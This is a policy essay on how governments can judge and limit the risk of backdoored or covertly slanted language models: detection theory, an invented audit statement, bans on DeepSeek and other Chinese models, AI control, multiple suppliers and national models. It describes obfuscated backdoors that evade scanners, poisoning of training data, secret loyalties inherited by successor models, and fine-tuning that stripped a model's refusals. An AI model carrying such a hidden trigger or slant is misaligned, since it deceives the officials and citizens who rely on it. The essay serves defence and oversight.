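Even if nobody can tell whether a model has a backdoor, it may be possible to tell whether a particular input activates one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker changes a model's answer to one trigger and to at most a tiny share of other inputs. The defender receives a model and one input and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

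The defender can train a fresh model on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then compare the two models' answers to the input being checked. The random inputs probably do not include the trigger, so the fresh model should answer as the suspect model would without it. If the two answers disagree, the suspect model may have been manipulated. Taking a majority vote among several fresh models makes the check more reliable.

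Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is possible for any class of models that an efficient program can learn from examples, provided the backdoor affects few enough inputs. Efficient defence is impossible for computer programs in general if secure obfuscation exists, as many cryptographers believe it does. An attacker could then hide the change so that an efficient defender would do barely better than guessing at detecting it, even when shown the trigger.

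Christiano and colleagues found a much faster check for one simple type of model, the decision tree. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and the defender only has to count the questions it asks before answering. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs an unusually long series to single them out. The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely. Christiano and colleagues hope that researchers will find similar checks for more complex models, but there are few examples so far.

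The game is easier for the defender than real life because the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues say that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily make the backdoor undetectable, and a real supplier can choose it. Training a fresh language model on the suspect model's answers would also be expensive, and might copy part of the hidden behaviour, as happened in the subliminal learning experiments. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process could help even when a model is obfuscated, which supports asking for training records as well as weights.

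Another approach removes backdoors without looking for them. Suppose a program adds most numbers correctly, but an attacker has corrupted its answer to 40 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 13, and asks for 40 + 13 and 25 − 13 instead. The answers are 53 and 12, which add up to 65. The attacker cannot predict the random number, so cannot know which other answers to corrupt. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, an error is very unlikely.

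*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to models that make predictions. One example is a tax agency whose supplier has built in a secret list of people whose returns the model never flags. The paper's methods need only queries and work even against undetectable backdoors, but they require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern. If the pattern is a straight line, for example, two correct predictions elsewhere on the line are enough to calculate what the suspicious one should be.

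The methods do not yet help with most of what officials use language models for, because no known pattern of this kind connects the right summary of one diplomatic cable with the right summaries of others. They might suit a narrow scoring task, but a ministry could perhaps train its own model for something that simple. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open whether more real-world problems have suitable patterns.

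### What an auditor can sign

An auditor can't truthfully certify that a language model has no backdoor. "We found no evidence of manipulation" can be true even if the auditor barely looked. A useful statement identifies the exact model tested, the access the auditor had, and what the tests would probably have found and could have missed.

Here is how such a statement might read after an inspection of an American open-weight model for a Danish ministry. The inspection and its results are invented.

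> Between 2 and 27 November 2026, we inspected the model whose file hashes appear in Annex A, with the conversation template and system prompt in Annex B. We had the weights and ran every test on the ministry's own machines, but the supplier did not give us its training data or any earlier checkpoint. We replayed 300,000 requests, chosen at random from those that ministry staff made in the past year, and our checks found no answer that met the definition of manipulation in Annex C. If future requests resemble these, we are 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 will produce an answer that our checks would recognise as manipulated. This limit does not cover documents written to activate a backdoor. In 800 blind comparisons with another supplier's model, on the subjects in Annex D, we found no statistically significant lean towards the United States. The test had about an 80 percent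 chance of detecting a lean if readers would judge this model's answer the more pro-American 55 percent of the time, but we could easily have missed a weaker one. Two scanners found no hidden trigger in the weights. In a trial on copies of this model, the scanners together detected 31 of 40 backdoors that our colleagues had planted, and wrongly flagged 2 of 60 copies without one. We do not know how often they would detect a backdoor that a supplier had tried to hide. We found no evidence of covert manipulation, but we cannot rule it out, and we know of no method that could. This statement applies only to the files and system prompt listed in the annexes, and it lapses if anyone changes them.

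## Deciding whether to use a model when doubt remains

The auditors' statement for the Danish ministry leaves doubt, as any honest statement about a language model must, but the ministry still has to decide what to do. It can refuse models from certain countries, run a downloaded copy for limited tasks, make inspection a condition of sale, divide its work among several suppliers, or use a model from its own country or an ally. Most governments will combine some of these. The right combination depends on the task, because a model that is too risky for one job may be acceptable for another.

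### Excluding models by country of origin

A great advantage of excluding a model is that the government doesn't have to find a backdoor in it first. If tests cannot rule out hidden behaviour, the government can consider who could force the supplier to add it. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) points out that Chinese developers are subject to their country's National Intelligence Law and may have to assist its intelligence services. Even an honest company might be unable to refuse. Exclusion is also easiest before a product has spread, and Fedasiuk reports that Chinese models went from 1 percent of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 percent a year later.

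The first bans came soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data that month, and in February Australia told its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from government devices. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the state governments of Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed wider bans on Chinese models. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* says Virginia acted partly because China's government might get access to users' data and because DeepSeek sent data without encryption. Both problems arise from using an app that sends data to China, so running a copy of the model on the state's own machines would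 avoid them.

The federal restriction came later and goes further. Under a 2018 law, a council of federal agencies can recommend excluding a supplier. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence services. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) shows that the first order took seven years. DHS issued its order on DeepSeek on 24 July 2026 and published it in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. The same applies to other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not apply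 to their national security systems.

The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it does not stop an agency from using Alibaba's Qwen, a model family that Hirundo found wrote weaker code for an American contractor. A bill called the No Adversarial AI Act would ban every model from a "foreign adversary" from federal systems, but Congress had not passed it by 19 October, when the Select Committee on the CCP published *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The bill allows exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. Private companies may still use Chinese models. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) describes American policy in October as a mix of procurement bans, technical defences and support for domestic competitors.

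### The House report of November 2026

The chairmen of two House committees, the Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want a much wider exclusion. They published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor. They did not present the three companies as lawbreakers. Bot Mutiny summarises their five findings:

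- American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, but this use is hard to track. Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading public repository.
- Companies choose these models for their price, quality and ease of customisation. The best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.
- US agencies believe that six leading Chinese developers copied abilities from American models on an industrial scale by collecting their answers and training on them, a practice called distillation.
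- Beijing uses free weights, state support and low prices to make other countries dependent on Chinese models.
- The risks are growing as the models become more capable.

The chairmen present their evidence on hidden behaviour under the fifth finding. They write that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", and cite research in which some of them wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. The coding studies so far make that difference plausible but do not prove it, and nobody has shown that a supplier intended it. The report has a classified annex, so the chairmen may have seen stronger evidence than they could publish.

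Much of the other evidence under this finding concerns a different danger, which is what criminals can do with freely available weights. An assessment by NIST and an American developer found that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself. For about $4,400, testers reduced the share of harmful requests it refused from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. The House Homeland Security Committee says that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn reportedly used a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. These are good reasons to worry about criminal use, but criminals can download the weights whether or not a ministry uses them, so banning such a model from government offices would not make these attacks any harder.

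The chairmen make 12 recommendations. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American programme to build open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, a standard for recording a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The standard and the bill of materials would help any buyer, including a European one that worries more about Washington than Beijing.

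The comparison with Huawei, on which the chairmen rely heavily, is only partly convincing. Britain gave itself seven years to remove Huawei from its 5G networks. DoorDash, which had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, told the committees that replacing one deep inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. Replacing a model is therefore much easier than replacing radio equipment, if the owner knows the model is there.

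### What exclusion misses

Buyers often do not know whose model a product is built on. The public learned of the Chinese model inside Cursor's Composer 2 only after an independent developer identified it. The DHS order covers products built with DeepSeek's models, but an agency can remove only the ones it can recognise. It is also unclear how far such a rule should reach. If an American company trained its own model from scratch on text generated by a Chinese model, a buyer would have to decide whether the result counted as Chinese.

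Companies can also keep operating in a country after its government has tried to exclude them. *Stranger Pings*, by the Select Committee on the CCP, describes Chinese telecoms companies that kept extensive operations in the United States after losing, or failing to get, the licences they needed.

A more serious weakness is that an origin rule approves domestic suppliers without any checks. In the fictional scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, the compromised coding assistant is American. Chinese operatives steal the login details of engineers at a leading American company, work out what its data filters miss, and fill public code repositories with poisoned code that will get through. The company discovers the problem nine months after release. By then nobody can separate safe code from poisoned code, and the country has to rewrite years of software. An origin rule would have made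 the outcome worse by moving more customers to the compromised model.

Excluding models also means losing their benefits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wants American legislators to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that companies in many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its members sell software, so they have an interest in cheap models, but the ranking in the House report supports their argument on quality. An American agency that gives up Chinese models can still buy the best hosted models from companies under American law, whereas a Danish ministry that excluded both Chinese and American models for the same reason would have to give up most of the world's leading models.

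### Running a downloaded copy for limited uses

For ordinary office work, a downloaded copy on the ministry's own machines is probably the easiest option to defend, because the supplier cannot see the documents, change the model or withdraw it. But running the model locally does not make its summaries any less biased, so this option depends on the ministry choosing carefully what to use the model for.

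A ministry can reduce the risk by limiting what the model reads, because an outsider who knows a trigger still has to get it into the model's input. Outsiders have little opportunity to do this if the model translates only texts that the ministry's staff wrote, but anyone can try if it reads incoming email. The ministry can also limit what the model does without a person's approval. A model that only drafts payment orders can do less damage than one that sends them.

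Banerjee and Aarne call this general approach AI control. They compare it with a change in network security, where engineers once trusted everything behind the firewall and now verify every user and device continually. A government would likewise keep taking precautions after a model had passed inspection, by recording what it does, confining it to narrow tasks and isolating it from systems it does not need. They consider control the least developed of the four defences they discuss, and see open questions about how well it works. A government should therefore not use it to justify giving a model a task that would be unacceptable if the checks failed.

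A local copy also falls behind newer models. The government has to buy machines, employ people to run them and inspect each new version before installing it. If the approved model is much worse than the chatbots officials have on their phones, some officials will use those instead, and the ministry's documents will end up with a foreign supplier.

### Requiring disclosure and inspection

A government can also refuse to buy a model from any supplier, foreign or domestic, that won't open its records and accept inspection. Unlike a rule based on the supplier's country, this covers a compromised domestic company. It may deter manipulation that inspectors would have trouble finding. Employees have more reason to refuse an improper order if they know an outsider will read the post-training data and the access records, and a false statement in a contract gives the buyer grounds to sue.

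Suppliers disclose little voluntarily. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and the 857 models probably include many variants of the same model. Safety tests also seldom look for covert manipulation. Still, a buyer who wants even basic information about these models will usually have to demand it.

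Demanding disclosure works only if the supplier wants the sale, so a strict rule might leave the ministry with a few weaker models whose makers cooperate. The ministry would do better to vary the requirement with the task, asking for little when the model translates leaflets and for the full post-training record when it advises on defence.

### Banerjee and Aarne's proposals

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to help American developers protect their models from tampering. They make four proposals:

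- **Practice attacks.** Teams from the intelligence services would try to break into developers' systems, and private security firms would try to poison test copies of their models. The programme would start with one or two volunteers and could become compulsory for large federal contractors in its third year.
- **Voluntary standards.** NIST would set security levels for developers and explain how to reach them.
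- **Shared warnings.** DHS would run a centre where developers, data-centre operators and security agencies exchanged information about attacks, with protection from competition law.
- **Research.** Government research agencies such as IARPA would hire three programme managers, to work on detecting manipulated models, securing the machines that train them, and controlling models that nobody fully trusts.

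The practice attacks are modelled on a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American infrastructure and military networks. The exercise revealed such poor defences that it helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command. The AI version would be less realistic, because attacking a real training run could ruin a very expensive model. Banerjee and Aarne are also unsure how to rehearse the poisoning of bulk training data, since later training might remove the effect.

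The proposed standards have three levels, each defined by the attacker a developer should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attacker | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, terrorists or disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | Routine operations by many foreign intelligence services | About 100, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 3 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000, for several years | Close to $1 billion |

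A purchasing office could write these levels into its contracts, though Banerjee and Aarne say that the second and third need more research first. The levels would be a good measure of how well a company keeps intruders and disloyal staff away from its models, but not of whether the company itself is honest. Tighter security at Crypto AG's factory would not have helped its customers, because its owners were doing the tampering.

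For the same reason, the proposals would help an American buyer more than a foreign one. The results of the practice attacks would be secret, and only American developers and agencies would be members of the warning centre. A European government might also be uneasy that American intelligence officers were practising how to get into the systems that train its models. The most useful part for foreign buyers is that the standards would cover proof of which model and system prompt a service is running.

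### Relying on several suppliers

If one supplier has manipulated its model, a model from another supplier might give a different answer and expose the problem. Banerjee and Aarne suggest research on systems in which several independent models must agree before a high-stakes action goes ahead. A second supplier also protects a ministry if the first cuts off its access.

How much this helps depends on whether the models' faults are independent. Suppose each of two models has a 1 percent chance of containing a particular manipulation. If the chances are independent, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both models contain it. But if the second model has a 20 percent chance of containing it whenever the first does, perhaps because both models learned from the same text, the chance that both contain it is 1 in 500. A ministry that assumed independence would underestimate this risk by a factor of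 20.

Different developers' models may not be independent of each other. Developers collect much of the same public text, so an outsider who poisons a popular website could reach all of them. They also train on each other's models, with or without permission. The House report describes Chinese copying of American models, and Zhou notes that Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to copy Claude in October 2026. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors through the training text it writes. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, a liking for the United Kingdom spread between different companies' models through ordinary answers, which suggests that a slant could also spread when one developer trains on another's model.

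A backdoor with a secret trigger is less likely than a slant to spread from one supplier's model to another's, because the answers that another company collects from the model would rarely include the triggered behaviour. Using several suppliers should therefore protect a government better against a backdoor that one supplier planted than against a slant that they all absorbed.

The ministry also has to choose suppliers that have unrelated models and answer to different governments. If it bought coding tools from both Cursor and Moonshot AI, it would be using two versions of one company's model. Two American suppliers might have unrelated models but would answer to the same government. Even models that nobody has tampered with often disagree. If two of them differed on 5 percent of a million judgements a year, officials would have 50,000 disagreements to settle, so it makes sense to require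 agreement only for important decisions.

### Building national or allied models

A government that has a model built at home can vet the staff, see the data and enforce its own law. The Swiss parliament's inquiry into Crypto AG reached a similar conclusion about cipher machines, and Switzerland now has its own public model, Apertus. A domestic model also reduces dependence on foreign suppliers, which can be a problem even without tampering. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that wide use of Chinese systems gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The House chairmen say that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

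Governments that depend on American models have reason to make the same argument about the US government, and they have responded in different ways. In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector that would run in German data centres. This addresses where the data goes, but the weights are still OpenAI's. France's armed forces ministry has instead signed a framework agreement with Mistral, a French company. That gives it a supplier under French law but fewer models to choose from.

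Building a competitive model is difficult even for the United States, as its tenth place among open-weight models shows. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress advanced a bill in September 2026 to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A smaller country would probably build a model good enough for routine work but well behind the leaders. Sharing the cost with allies would help, but each partner would have to trust the others' engineers.

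A national model needs the same inspection as any other model. The quickest way to make one is to download a foreign model and train it further in the local language, which could leave a backdoor partly intact. Training a new model from scratch on a foreign model's answers is safer, but might still pass on the foreign model's biases. Even a model built entirely at home is a tempting target for foreign spies and for the government of the day, which might want the civil service's AI assistant to covertly favour it.

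### One model, three uses

Suppose the Danish ministry in the invented audit is responsible for energy. It can run the inspected American model on its own machines, and it has three uses in mind: translating public documents, drafting policy briefs and writing code for the power grid. A simple calculation shows why one answer will not do for all three:

break-even probability = yearly cost of doing without the model ÷ average yearly loss if it is manipulated

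If the ministry thinks the chance of manipulation is higher than this, it should do without the model. The amounts in the table are invented.

| Use | Cost of doing without | Average loss if manipulated | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating public documents | €400,000 | €200,000 | Over 100% |
| Drafting policy briefs | €1 million | €50 million | 2% |
| Writing code for the grid | €2 million | €1 billion | 0.2% |

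Given the scanners' error rates in the auditors' trial, an official who put the chance of a backdoor at 1 percent before the clean scan should now put it at about 0.23 percent, and a colleague who started at 30 percent should now put it at about 9 percent. Both would use the model for translation and refuse it for the grid, though the first official's estimate is only just above the 0.2 percent limit for the grid. Only the first official would use it for the briefs. Real estimates would be much less certain than these, especially for a supplier that had tried to evade the scanners, so the grid decision should not depend on the difference between 0.23 and 0.2 percent.

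**Translation.** The worst plausible harm is that a translation changes the meaning of a rule, so that foreign residents miss a deadline or lose a subsidy. Software can check that every date and amount matches the Danish original, and a translator can read everything with legal force and a random sample of the rest. If 1 in 100 documents contained a harmful change, a sample of 200 would have about an 87 percent chance of including at least one. If 1 in 1,000 did, the chance would be only 18 percent. The remaining risk is mainly rare errors and slightly slanted wording, in texts that anybody can compare with the original. The ministry can reasonably use the model, provided it states that the Danish version is binding.

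**Policy briefs.** The worst plausible harm is a bad decision that nobody traces to the model. For example, the ministry might sign a 20-year contract for American gas after a series of briefs that each gave the alternatives slightly too little space. Officials can list the options and main facts before they read the draft, then check what it left out. They can also compare it with a draft from a French model. These checks would catch a missing option more reliably than a consistent difference in emphasis, and the audit could easily have missed a lean below 55 percent.

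The two officials can settle most of their disagreement by dividing the work by subject. An American supplier has little to gain from manipulating a brief on insulating Danish schools, so the ministry can let the model draft it and hold a named official responsible for the result. The ministry should keep the model away from gas contracts and anything else it negotiates with the United States. Some subjects will be hard to classify. A brief on electricity prices for data centres looks domestic, but the largest customers may be American technology companies.

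A flaw in the software that controls switches at substations could let an attacker cut off power to a city in winter. Engineers could attack the code on a simulated grid, and a second team could review every line. These checks would find many ordinary mistakes, but they could miss sabotage, because a saboteur would choose a flaw that looked like an ordinary mistake and appeared only in unusual conditions. Engineers also have far fewer ready-made attacks for testing substation software than for testing websites. Nobody can say how much of the possible €1 billion loss from such an attack the checks would prevent.

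The ministry should therefore not let the model write software that controls the grid. It can still use the model to look for flaws in code that people have written. If the engineers write their own corrections, a manipulated model could fail to report a flaw but could not add one. The engineers should also not treat code as approved because the model reported no flaws. Rejecting the model would achieve little if they replaced it with another that nobody had inspected. The €2 million in the table is the cost of having people write the grid-control software.

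These decisions apply only to the version that the auditors examined. If the supplier releases a better one, the ministry could start using it for translation almost at once, because the safeguards there depend almost entirely on checking the output rather than on the audit. It would have to test the new version for slant before using it for the briefs, and the rule for the grid would stay the same even if the new version passed every test.
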